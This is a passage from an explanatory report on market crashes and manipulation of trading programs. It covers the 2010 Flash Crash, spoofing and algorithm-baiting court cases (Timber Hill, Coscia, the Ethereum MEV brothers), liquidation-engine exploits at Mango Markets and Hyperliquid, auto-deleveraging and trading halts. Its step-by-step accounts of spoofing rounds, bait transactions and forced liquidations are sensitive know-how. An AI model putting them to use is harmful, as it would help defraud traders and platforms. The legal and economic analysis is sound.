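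Another data problem lasted into the recovery. According to ForexLive (2010), New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes from 2:44. The E-mini was already climbing steeply by 2:49, so its buyers evidently did not need every feed to work. The halt remains the better-supported explanation for the turn in the E-mini, although the evidence comes from a single event in which several things changed within seconds.

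### The exchange's objection

CME Group maintained that its markets had "functioned properly" and that the fund had a legitimate reason to sell. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the same statement, it put the fund's share of all sales over a shorter period at less than 5% (passage reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that about 80% of E-mini trading came from traders who bought and sold again within the day, so the percentages are less reassuring than they look. A more useful comparison is with fundamental sellers, who did not buy back. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt. That was more than two fifths of fundamental sellers' net sales, and slightly more than the gap between those sales and fundamental buyers' net purchases. If everyone else had behaved the same, the two sides would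 have been roughly in balance without the fund's sales.

CME Group was right, though, that the order alone cannot explain the crash. The market had absorbed orders as large before, and it absorbed the second half of this one while the price was rising. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reports that in 2015, after the arrest, the company said it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which placed the triggering event in the futures market. CME Group also had an interest in that conclusion, since it ran the exchange where the fall began.

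Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the connection between markets. According to Aldrich and colleagues, they obtained Waddell & Reed's own trading records and compared them with snapshots of the order book taken 25 milliseconds apart. They found large opportunities for arbitrage both before and after the halt. Such opportunities normally vanish almost at once, because arbitrageurs buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one. If arbitrageurs had stopped doing this, the E-mini lost a group of buyers just when buyers were needed, and its price had to fall further to attract others.

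Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The records contradict the claim by Nanex, a market data firm, that the fund never sold directly to waiting buyers and only posted offers for others to accept. They also make it more plausible that the fund's own orders helped use up the bids.

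### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues revised their paper for more than five years, and their conclusion about high-frequency traders became milder. In December 2010 they wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In the May 2014 version they wrote that these traders contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants. In the summary of the final version, which a journal accepted in June 2016, they reported only that the traders' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell".

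To reach that last finding, the researchers measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price on 3, 4 and 5 May, then tested statistically whether the relationship was different during the fall on 6 May. It was nearly the same for high-frequency traders but changed for the slower market makers, some of whom did not trade at all that day.

The milder wording is consistent with the earlier versions, because a strategy that does little harm in a calm market can make a fall worse in a thin one. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the selling that hit the best bid. They sold 55% of the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped, but 15% of the first 100 at the new, lower bid. They sold quickly at the old bid, then left most of the selling at the lower one to others. They behaved in much the same way on 6 May, when buyers were scarce.

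The final version by Kirilenko and colleagues still reports that the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, while the price fell significantly further. It does not claim that one caused the other, because holdings and prices affect each other within the same second. The high-frequency traders were also too small a group to have stopped the fall without changing how they traded. During the four days, their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500.

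No program is known to have malfunctioned in the E-mini that afternoon. The fund's algorithm followed its 9% rule, and the high-frequency traders kept their positions small, as usual. Testing any of these programs alone in a normal market might have found nothing wrong.

### Sarao's part in the crash

The 2010 staff report does not mention Sarao. In its 2015 complaint, the CFTC alleged that his false orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the E-mini book for about two hours on 6 May and contributed to the crash. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of the traders who could see those orders acted on them.

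Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's move prices. They used the exchange's record of every change to the ten visible price levels to measure, on a variety of days, how an imbalance between buy and sell orders at each level related to later price movements. Sell orders built up heavily in the hour before the crash, but only deep in the order book, which fits Sarao's method of keeping his orders several price levels above the best ask. They found little or no relationship between imbalances at that depth and later prices, and the statistically significant effects they did find were minuscule.

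Experts working for the CFTC and the Department of Justice had concluded the opposite, that deep imbalances significantly affect price. The research on bitcoin orders described earlier also found a measurable effect some distance from the best price, though in a different market years later. Tests of this kind estimate a typical effect, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been watching the deep orders on 6 May. They also concede that nobody can now rule out that these orders helped drive ordinary traders out of a nervous market.

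Sarao switched off his layering program at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so his layered orders were not in the book while the price collapsed. Removing that many sell orders should, if anything, have helped the price. He could still have contributed to the crash earlier, because two hours of apparent selling pressure may have persuaded some buyers to cancel their orders, and those buyers would not necessarily have returned as soon as his orders disappeared. Kirilenko and colleagues' account-level data cannot be used to test this, because the data cover completed trades and his layered orders almost never traded.

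He later admitted manipulating the price on 6 May. The admission shows that he broke the law that day but not that he caused the crash, because a false order counts as manipulation even if it moves the price by only one step for a few seconds. He made the admission as part of a settlement, so the two sides' experts did not test each other's statistics at a trial.

He ran the same program for hours on 4 May and the market did not crash, so his orders alone were not enough to cause a crash. A 75,000-contract sale alone is not enough either. On 6 May, by contrast, a very large seller paid no attention to price while buyers were already withdrawing. Aldrich and colleagues simulated these conditions and produced a flash crash without any spoofing. In their model, the danger rises with the number of fast traders who use up waiting orders, relative to the number of slower investors.

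They conclude that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. They add that even if he was a necessary cause, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash.

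## Outwitting a program whose rule is known: three court cases

Sarao pleaded guilty, so no trial court had to distinguish clever trading from deception in his case. Courts in Norway, Chicago and New York did, in cases where the losers were mostly programs that reacted predictably. The Norwegian and New York defendants were cleared, and the Chicago defendant was sentenced to three years in prison.

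### Timber Hill's quotes

Timber Hill, a US broker, ran a program that quoted buying and selling prices for Norwegian shares. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how it changed its quotes after small trades. Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" once he had traded against it a few times, according to Information Age. Police accused the pair of using this knowledge to inflate the share prices of three companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange, as Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reported.

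An invented example shows how such a rule can lose money, though Timber Hill's actual formula may have differed. Suppose a program bids 9.90 kroner for a share, asks 10.10, and raises both prices by 0.10 after every purchase, no matter how many shares the buyer takes.

| Trader's action | Price | Program's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 10.10 | 10.00 and 10.20 |
| Buys 10 | 10.20 | 10.10 and 10.30 |
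| Buys 10 | 10.30 | 10.20 and 10.40 |
| Buys 10 | 10.40 | 10.30 and 10.50 |
| Buys 10 | 10.50 | 10.40 and 10.60 |
| Sells 1,040 | 10.40 | |

The trader pays 10,514 kroner, receives 10,816 and keeps 302. The program's flaw is that it counts trades and ignores their size. If it raised its prices by 0.10 for every 1,000 shares bought, the four small purchases would barely change them, and the trader would lose about 100 kroner. The learning program that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied exploited a milder version of the same flaw.

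Few people traded the Norwegian shares, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*. That probably helped the day traders, because in a heavily traded share other sellers would have appeared as the price rose.

A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. Veiby, who had made more of the trades, received a suspended sentence of 120 days and a fine of about £18,000. Larsen received a suspended sentence of 90 days and a fine of about £11,500. These figures come from *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm*, a press report reposted on a forum. According to the report, the fines roughly matched the men's profits, which therefore totalled about £30,000. Veiby's lawyer, Anders Brosveet, accepted that his client could predict the program but denied that this made him "responsible for what the computer did".

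The men won on appeal, the prosecutors appealed that ruling, and in 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted the men by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. AmCham Norway instead says the traders brought the final appeal. One of the majority's reasons was that the men had acted with full transparency. Two expert witnesses had also testified that this kind of trading was common practice.

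Transparency is a reasonable way to distinguish these trades from a spoof. Each small purchase was real, and the trader paid for it. Timber Hill could see the purchases but not their purpose, since someone who buys ten shares to move a quote looks the same as someone who wants ten shares. Two of the five judges would have decided the case the other way.

### Michael Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, also set out to make other people's programs react. In 2011 he had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two trading programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he used for about ten weeks. They placed a small order that he wanted filled, often for as few as five contracts, and much larger orders on the opposite side of the book.

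*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures, where prices move in steps of five units. Coscia offered five contracts for sale at 32755, just above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so that demand seemed to be climbing towards his offer, and someone bought the five contracts. Next he bid for five at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, his small bid was filled, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him one price step on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

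Sarao protected his false orders by keeping them away from the best price. Coscia put his close to it, where they had more influence, and relied on speed to protect them. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

Park, the most damaging witness, testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or earlier if one of them began to trade or the small order had traded in full. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

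Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were in the book, and sometimes people did. He said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had built a program around that. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud after a seven-day trial. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) cites the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, dated 3 November 2015.

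On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague, because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing tangible distinguished his orders from theirs. The appeal court answered that the difference is the trader's intent when placing the order. A stop-loss order may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the price reaches a certain level. The owner of a fill-or-kill order also wants it to trade, though the exchange cancels it unless it can trade in full at once. Coscia's programs, by contrast, withdrew an order when it was about to trade. The court upheld both convictions and the sentence in August 2017.

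The court listed six pieces of evidence of his intent. Two came from Park, and the other four were statistics from order records, such as how often the large orders traded and how long they lasted. Investigators could collect similar statistics about a program that had learned to spoof by itself, but they would have no witness like Park to connect the pattern to a person's intent.

The fraud charge required the deception to be material, which the trial judge defined as "capable of influencing the decision of the person to whom it is addressed". Coscia wanted a stricter test, based on what a reasonable trader would consider important. The appeal court held that his deception would have been material under that test too, citing, among other evidence, testimony that his large orders had tricked other firms' algorithms. A trader at Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from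 Teza Technologies put his losses at $10,000 in an hour. Some firms stopped trading in the market.

### Bait for Ethereum's sandwich bots

Ethereum is a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in batches called blocks. Pending transactions wait in a queue that anyone can read, and bots search it for opportunities to profit. DL News describes a common tactic, the sandwich, in which a bot buys just before someone else's large order and sells just after it. Suppose a token costs $1.00 and a pending purchase will raise it to $1.10. The bot buys first at about $1.00 and sells at about $1.10, and the other buyer pays more than they would have without the bot.

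The profit is nearly certain if the transactions happen in that order. If the purchase in the middle disappears, the bot is left holding tokens it bought for immediate resale. Its owner therefore depends on nobody rearranging the block.

Prosecutors said that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, spent months planning to do this. In April 2023 they placed eight bait transactions. The bots responded because the transactions looked like the purchases they were programmed to exploit, and they could not detect that the buyer could also alter the block.

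Most Ethereum validators, the computers that approve blocks, use software called MEV-Boost to leave the ordering of transactions to specialists. A relay passes the finished block to the validator. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, the brothers sent a relay a signed summary containing false entries, which the relay did not check before releasing the block's contents. The brothers then inserted their own transactions, which took about $25 million from the bots' owners in roughly 12 seconds. One bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. A kill switch would have been little use to its owner, because the bot had already committed the money by the time anything looked wrong.

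The government charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*, at trial in Manhattan in autumn 2025 the government called the scheme a "bait and switch", while the defence said the brothers had played by Ethereum's rules and compared them to a baseball player stealing a base. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief against the prosecution's "honest validator" theory of fraud, which roughly treats anyone who acts as a validator as having promised to behave like an honest one. DL News' *How the trial of two brothers tests 'code is law' tenet* reports that a crypto think tank worried a criminal court would end up writing "a novel and alien code of conduct" for validators.

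The two sides also disagreed over what the jury had to find about the brothers' state of mind. Judge Jessica Clarke told jurors that acting wrongfully meant acting with a bad purpose, and that the brothers need not have known they were breaking the law. After three weeks of evidence and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree and she declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Within days prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported.

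The defence asked Clarke to acquit instead. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the hearing was largely about whether a proposed transaction is a promise. Prosecutors said the brothers had deceived the bots by switching the bait from a purchase to a sale, and had deceived the relay with an invalid signature. Patrick Looby, James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, replied that the bait carried no promise that transactions would appear in any particular order. He cited the acquittal of Avraham Eisenberg, whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding the lending platform Mango Markets.

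On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge, with no retrial. She found that the false entries could not be material because they "had no effect on the behavior" of the relay, which never checked them. The scheme might have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but that did not make it fraud. She also ruled that the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentations and had not taken place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

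### Real trades and false signals

The Ethereum scheme is easiest to compare with the others if the bait and the signature are kept apart:

| Signal | Did a program act on it? | Was it false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trades against Timber Hill | Yes | No, the traders bought the shares | Acquittal |
| Coscia's large orders | Yes | Yes, he meant to cancel them | Conviction |
| The brothers' bait transactions | Yes | No, according to Clarke | Acquittal |
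| The brothers' signed summary | The relay ignored the false entries | Yes | Acquittal |

Only Coscia's orders were both false and effective. In these cases, the courts have so far allowed people to make real trades knowing that a program will overreact to them, but not to produce the same reaction by sending a signal that misstates their intentions. The cases fall under different laws in two countries, and no court has laid this down as a rule.

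An older American case, *United States v. Radley*, supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors accused a group of propane traders of misleading the market with high bids. The court rejected the claim that the bids were misleading, because the traders were willing to honour every one and bought the propane when sellers accepted. Coscia's lawyers relied on *Radley*, but Ripple answered that the propane traders had not built a program to avoid the transactions it was offering.

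The brothers' bait is the hardest item to classify. Like Coscia's large orders, it invited a program to act on something the sender planned to take away. One difference is that a futures order is an offer to trade with whoever accepts it, so placing one tells others that the sender is willing, while a pending Ethereum purchase offers nothing to the bot that trades ahead of it. The bot's owner is guessing what will happen next, and Looby argued that nobody had promised the guess would be right. That is a decent argument, but the brothers chose those transactions because the bots would act on that guess.

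Where the trading took place also mattered. Congress had banned spoofing on futures exchanges, and convicting Coscia of it did not require proof that his orders moved the price. Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", and prosecutors had to fit the brothers' conduct into a general fraud law. She ruled only on whether the evidence could support the charges they chose, and expressly left open whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

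### Who should bear the loss

The best argument against liability is that trading programs themselves make money by spotting patterns in how others trade. Techdirt's *Traders Convicted For Figuring Out Auto Trading Algorithm* asked whether it would have been illegal for Timber Hill's program to exploit a pattern in the behaviour of human traders. If not, punishing people for doing the same to the program gives it a protection that people lack. Punishment also protects poor design, because a firm that can call the police when its program loses money has less reason to test it, and the firm is usually best placed to find the fault. In the invented example above, Timber Hill could have fixed the fault just by taking the size of each trade into account.

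The case for liability is strongest where there is no such easy fix. The firms that Coscia misled were reading the order book, which is sensible for a trading program and, in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, usually good for the market as a whole. If the law left these firms to protect themselves, honest traders would bear part of the harm, because their real orders would count for less.

The argument about poor design also assumes that the person who loses the money wrote the bad program. Timber Hill did, but the bots' owners lost $25 million partly through a fault in a relay, which was someone else's software. The fraud charge failed because the relay did not check the false entries. If it had read them and relied on them, the prosecution's case would have been stronger. Clarke's reasoning follows from the law of fraud, which concerns lies that work, but it leaves people with less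 protection when the program between them and a liar checks nothing.

The program's owner is not always the only one who loses money. Ripple pointed out that anyone who traded against Coscia's small orders did so at a distorted price, whether or not they had paid attention to the decoys. Real trades could also distort the price for others. An ordinary investor who bought one of the Oslo shares just after a run of small purchases would have paid Timber Hill's raised price, and the Supreme Court's acquittal gave that investor no remedy.

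## Forcing automatic liquidations: Mango Markets and Hyperliquid

On cryptocurrency exchanges, manipulators often exploit the exchange's own liquidation engine, the software that automatically closes borrowers' positions. The engine is predictable because it acts whatever the state of the market, and outsiders can often estimate when it will do so.

Much of this borrowing takes place in perpetual futures, or perpetuals, which track the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. They dominate trading in crypto derivatives, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). The buyer puts up only part of the position's value, called the margin.

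### The price at which a position closes

Suppose a trader buys Q contracts at price P₀ with leverage L, which means putting up a margin of P₀Q/L. At a later price P, the trader's equity is the margin plus the profit or minus the loss:

$$E = \frac{P_0Q}{L} + Q(P - P_0)$$

The exchange requires this equity to be at least a fraction m of the position's current value. That minimum, mPQ, is the maintenance margin, and the engine acts when equity falls to it. Setting E equal to mPQ and solving for P gives the liquidation price:

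$$P_{\text{liq}} = P_0\,\frac{1 - 1/L}{1 - m}$$

With L = 10 and m = 5%, this is 0.9/0.95, or 94.7% of the entry price, so a fall of about 5.3% triggers liquidation. The threshold is a fall of about 15.8% with leverage of 5, and 1.8% with leverage of 15. Q cancels out of the formula, so the size of the position doesn't affect its liquidation price.

Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange for perpetuals, publishes a version of this formula that also covers short positions. Borrowers need the formula to know how close they are to liquidation, but anyone else can use it too. According to Hyperliquid's documentation, the exchange applies it to a "mark price", which combines prices from outside exchanges with its own order book. Someone who wants to force a liquidation therefore has to move prices in several places, unless the token hardly trades anywhere.

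One liquidation can set off another. In this invented example, three traders with leverage of 10 bought at different prices, and each forced sale lowers the price by 2.5%:

| Entry price | Liquidation price | Price after the forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.74 | 92.37 |
| 98 | 92.84 | 90.06 |
| 96 | 90.95 | 87.81 |

Somebody who pushes the price from 100 to 94.74 causes a total fall of 12.2%. If each sale lowered the price by only 1%, the first would leave it at 93.79, and the second trader would keep their position.

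Some engines therefore sell in pieces. Felix, a project with perpetual markets on Hyperliquid, describes a rule for positions above 100,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The engine first sends only 20% of the position to the order book. If it has to liquidate the same trader again within 30 seconds, it sends the rest. This helps in a brief dip but does little in a steep fall, because the second order follows within seconds.

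### Selling ahead of someone who must sell

A trader who can foresee a forced sale has a reason to make it worse. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled a market with a few large traders and many ordinary investors, who buy more only if the price falls. The price is

$$p = \mu - \lambda(S - X)$$

where μ is what the asset will eventually be worth on average, S is the total supply, X is the amount the large traders hold, and λ is how far the price moves for each share they buy or sell.

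In their main example, μ is 140, S is 40 and λ is 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, so the price starts at 116. One runs into trouble and has to sell everything. The other, the predator, knows this and sells its 8 shares at the same time, which lowers the price to 100. Once the forced seller has finished, the predator buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price recovers to 110.

The predator sells its 8 shares at an average of 108 and buys them back at an average of 104, a gain of 32. The forced seller also gets an average of 108, but would have got 112 by selling alone, and so loses 32. The predator's whole profit comes from the forced seller. The predator can profit even by selling below 110, where the price will end up, because the forced seller's remaining sales will first push the price lower still.

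Competition among predators weakens the effect, since each wants to buy back before the others do. In a second set of examples, the model's lowest price is 3.3 points below its final level with two predators and 0.3 points below with 18. If the other large traders have plenty of unused money, they start buying at once and nobody preys on the seller. Announcing a forced sale can therefore help the seller when there are many potential buyers and hurt when there are few.

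Predatory traders can also cause the distress they profit from. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, traders had to sell out if their wealth, which depended on the price, fell below a threshold. One trader's failure could then cause three others to fail who would otherwise have survived. A principal at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998, made the same point by comparing markets with hurricane insurance. Selling more policies does not make a hurricane more likely, but in markets "the people who know you have sold the insurance can make it happen".

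Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise large traders to keep their risk rules confidential and flexible. This is good advice for a hedge fund, but an exchange would find it hard to follow. Customers could not judge their own risk under a secret liquidation rule, and a flexible rule would let the exchange choose whose positions to close.

The model suggests another remedy, which is to stop trading and have everyone submit orders to a single auction. The predator can then no longer sell ahead of the falling price. In the main example, the predator stays out of the auction, and the price falls to 108 instead of 100.

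### Mango Markets, October 2022

A lending platform that values collateral at the market price can lose money when the price rises as well as when it falls. Mango Markets let customers trade and borrow through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how Eisenberg traded with himself in October 2022 to inflate the value of the platform's token, MNGO. Prosecutors said that he then used MNGO perpetuals as collateral to borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency from other users, and that he never intended to repay it.

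Someone who pushes up the price of a thinly traded token makes a large paper profit, but selling the token pushes the price back down, which usually limits this kind of manipulation. Borrowing against the inflated position avoided this problem by turning the paper profit into other assets without a sale. Once the price falls back, the liquidation engine can close the position but can't recover the loan, because no real buyer would have paid that much for the collateral.

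Eisenberg profited from a price he had moved himself, whereas a predatory trader in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's sense profits from the way someone else's sales move the price.

Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". In April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors then had to decide whether to retry him on those two charges.

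The wire fraud charge required a false statement, and Subramanian found none. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing the button marked "borrow" committed anyone to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured its value itself.

Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also pointed to Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. They argued that the smart contracts were no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, and that the people who controlled the contracts could pause them, as they did in response to Eisenberg.

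The user guide is the prosecutors' better evidence, because it suggests that a borrower would have understood the money to be a loan. The comparison with a bank is weaker because a bank's software typically relies on what applicants say about themselves, whereas Mango's relied on a market price. That price was misleading, but Eisenberg had not stated it to anyone. Clarke faced a similar difficulty with the relay in the Peraire-Bueno case.

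According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Mango's design was relevant to what counted as fraud on Mango, but not to the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other platforms, which the court judged by its effect on the wider market. A trader who moves a price on one exchange to exploit the rules of another can therefore still be charged with manipulation after the ruling, even if the platform's code allows the trade.

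### JELLY, March 2025

If Hyperliquid's engine cannot close a failing position in the order book and the trader's equity drops below two-thirds of the maintenance margin, a vault called HLP takes over the position. The vault keeps the maintenance margin as a buffer, so on average it makes money on these takeovers. If the vault cannot keep the exchange solvent, the exchange closes the position against traders on the winning side, as OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* explains.

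In March 2025 a trader exploited the vault's obligation to take over liquidated positions. The trader opened a large short position in JELLYJELLY (JELLY), a token with a small market value, and then pushed up the token's price, Blockworks reported. The short lost money until the engine liquidated it, and the vault took it over while the price was still rising.

FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) put the vault's short position at 392 million tokens, so every further one-cent rise cost it another $3.9 million. Buying the tokens back would have pushed the price up further, and waiting exposed the vault to unlimited losses. The trader had an unrealised profit of $8.2 million. Since the short had lost money, that profit must have come from bets on a rising price.

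The vault was now like the distressed trader in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, except that it was short, so a predator would buy. Its position was public, and people watching the blockchain followed its losses past $10 million. FXStreet reported a potential loss of $12 million. The exchanges Binance and OKX quickly listed JELLY perpetuals, which gave traders two more places to bet on the token. Some users speculated that the vault would lose its entire balance if JELLY's total market value reached $150 million.

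Hyperliquid's validators then voted to delist the token. They closed every open position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short. At that price the vault made a profit of about $703,000.

Hyperliquid had good reason to act quickly, because the trader's gain would have come largely out of other users' money. According to the exchange, the vault's profits go to the community rather than to the exchange's operator. An ordinary halt would have stopped the price from rising further but left the vault with the position. Auto-deleveraging, the last of the exchange's three steps, was meant for losses the vault could not cover, and the vault could still cover its losses.

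The settlement price is much harder to defend. Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* reported that traders who had bet on a rise lost money when the exchange replaced the market price with a far lower one. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the manipulation. The validators could have chosen a price that left the platform's own vault with little or no loss, but they chose one that turned its loss of more than $10 million into a profit. Squiffs's *Hyperliquid Token Tanks as Another Vault Attack Sparks Controversy* reported that closing the position at a profit cast doubt on the exchange's claim to be decentralised, meaning that no small group controls it.

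Hyperliquid partly answered the complaint about money by promising, in a statement reproduced by ForkLog, that a foundation would fully compensate all users except for "flagged addresses". It also said it would change how it manages risk. But it still decided whom to flag, after the event and with its own vault's money at stake. A price rule published in advance, such as an average from before the suspicious trading began, would have protected the vault without letting the validators choose the price.

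The delisting worked as a circuit breaker for one contract, but the vote also cancelled the gains, whereas a halt or a kill switch leaves past gains and losses in place. Cancelling gains is a stronger deterrent because a manipulator may carry out the scheme successfully and still collect nothing, but it also puts honest traders' gains at risk.

### 10 October 2025

In October 2025 Hyperliquid used its last step, auto-deleveraging, on a large scale. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* cites contemporary reports of one of the largest liquidation cascades in the history of crypto derivatives, during which several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraged positions.

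*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) analysed what happened on Hyperliquid. Bitcoin, ether and solana fell by roughly 10 to 20% that day, and several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value. With a maintenance margin of 5%, a 47% fall liquidates a position with only 2x leverage, so even fairly cautious borrowers in those coins would have lost their positions.

Auto-deleveraging covers a losing trader's debt out of a winning trader's profit. Suppose one trader buys 1,000 contracts at 100 with a margin of 10,000, and another sells 1,000 short at the same price. At 90, the buyer's margin is gone. If the price drops to 85 before anyone can close the position, the buyer owes 5,000 and may never pay it, while the short seller is 15,000 ahead. The exchange closes the two positions against each other at 90, so the short seller gets 10,000 and the remaining 5,000 covers the debt.

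*Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this as a last resort that spreads losses among winning traders by a public rule. It says the closest traditional counterpart is the clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a futures trade. A crypto exchange needs an immediate rule more than a clearing house does, because its customers often hold their own coins and it may have no practical way to recover a debt from them later.

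On Hyperliquid, the exchange closed $2.047 billion of positions in this way on 10 October, in a burst that lasted about five minutes, from 21:16 to 21:21 UTC. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* picks out three waves, which together made up about a third of the total:

| Wave | Positions closed | Main coins |
|---|---|---|
| First | $177 million | HYPE, PUMP, FARTCOIN |
| Second | $93 million | |
| Third | $387 million | Ether, solana, bitcoin, XRP |

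An ordinary liquidation sends a sell order to the order book and can lower the price for the next borrower. Auto-deleveraging matches two existing positions without sending a sell order. In the toy model of a cascade, auto-deleveraging should lower k when the order book has run out of buyers.

It can also create new sellers. Many short positions are hedges. A trader who owns bitcoin and has sold perpetuals against it is protected if the price falls. If the exchange closes the perpetuals during a crash, the trader loses that protection and may well sell the bitcoin, possibly on another exchange. Customers are then selling in place of the exchange's liquidation engine.

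The exchange took profits from winning traders to cover a loss, as the validators had in the JELLY case, but this time it followed a published rule. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* treats the choice of whose profits to take as an optimisation problem and uses the October waves as test cases.

### Was there a deliberate trigger?

The best-documented trigger for this cascade is an abrupt announcement about tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), which compares seven crypto cascades, links this one to the announcement and dates its start to 20:50. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) covers the same seven events and calls this one a "collateral-depeg cascade". A depeg is a fall in the price of an asset that is supposed to hold a fixed value. If traders have posted that asset as collateral, their positions can be liquidated even when the prices they bet on have not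 moved, because their margin is worth less. This is the reverse of Mango, where the collateral was overvalued.

Researchers have looked for warning signs in prices before such cascades. A market close to a tipping point may take longer to settle after small disturbances, which makes each price movement more like the one before it. Five of the seven cascades showed this pattern. The October cascade did not, and neither did one in February 2025 that also followed tariff news. The pattern's absence is consistent with a sudden outside shock, but that shock could be either news or a manipulator selling a large amount without warning. The pattern did appear before another tariff-related cascade, in April 2025, so it is not a reliable way to tell whether news caused a cascade.

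*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* also describes the chain of liquidations as subcritical, which corresponds to k below 1 in the toy model. Such a chain dies out unless something keeps it going. In October, that could have been the tariff news, ordinary traders' fear, or predators selling ahead of liquidations they could foresee.

It remains unknown whether anyone pushed prices down on purpose. Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* had to infer forced selling from its effects, such as the number of contracts still open. Such figures cannot distinguish panic selling from selling meant to force others out. Investigators would need account-level records from several exchanges, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the Flash Crash, to find out who sold first on 10 October and whether the same accounts bought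 back at the bottom.

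## Trading halts in New York in 2015, China in 2016 and New York in 2020

The five-second halt in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 did not cover individual stocks, and many of them kept falling. US exchanges soon introduced a rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) reports that this rule paused large stocks too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and that the auctions used to restart trading worked poorly. Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace the rule in 2013.

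### Bands for single stocks, thresholds for the whole market

The earlier rule reacted to completed trades, whereas Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) prevents trades outside a price band and reacts to orders that reach the band's edge. The centre of the band moves only when the five-minute average price has changed by at least 1%, under the LULD Plan. For a large stock at $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25.

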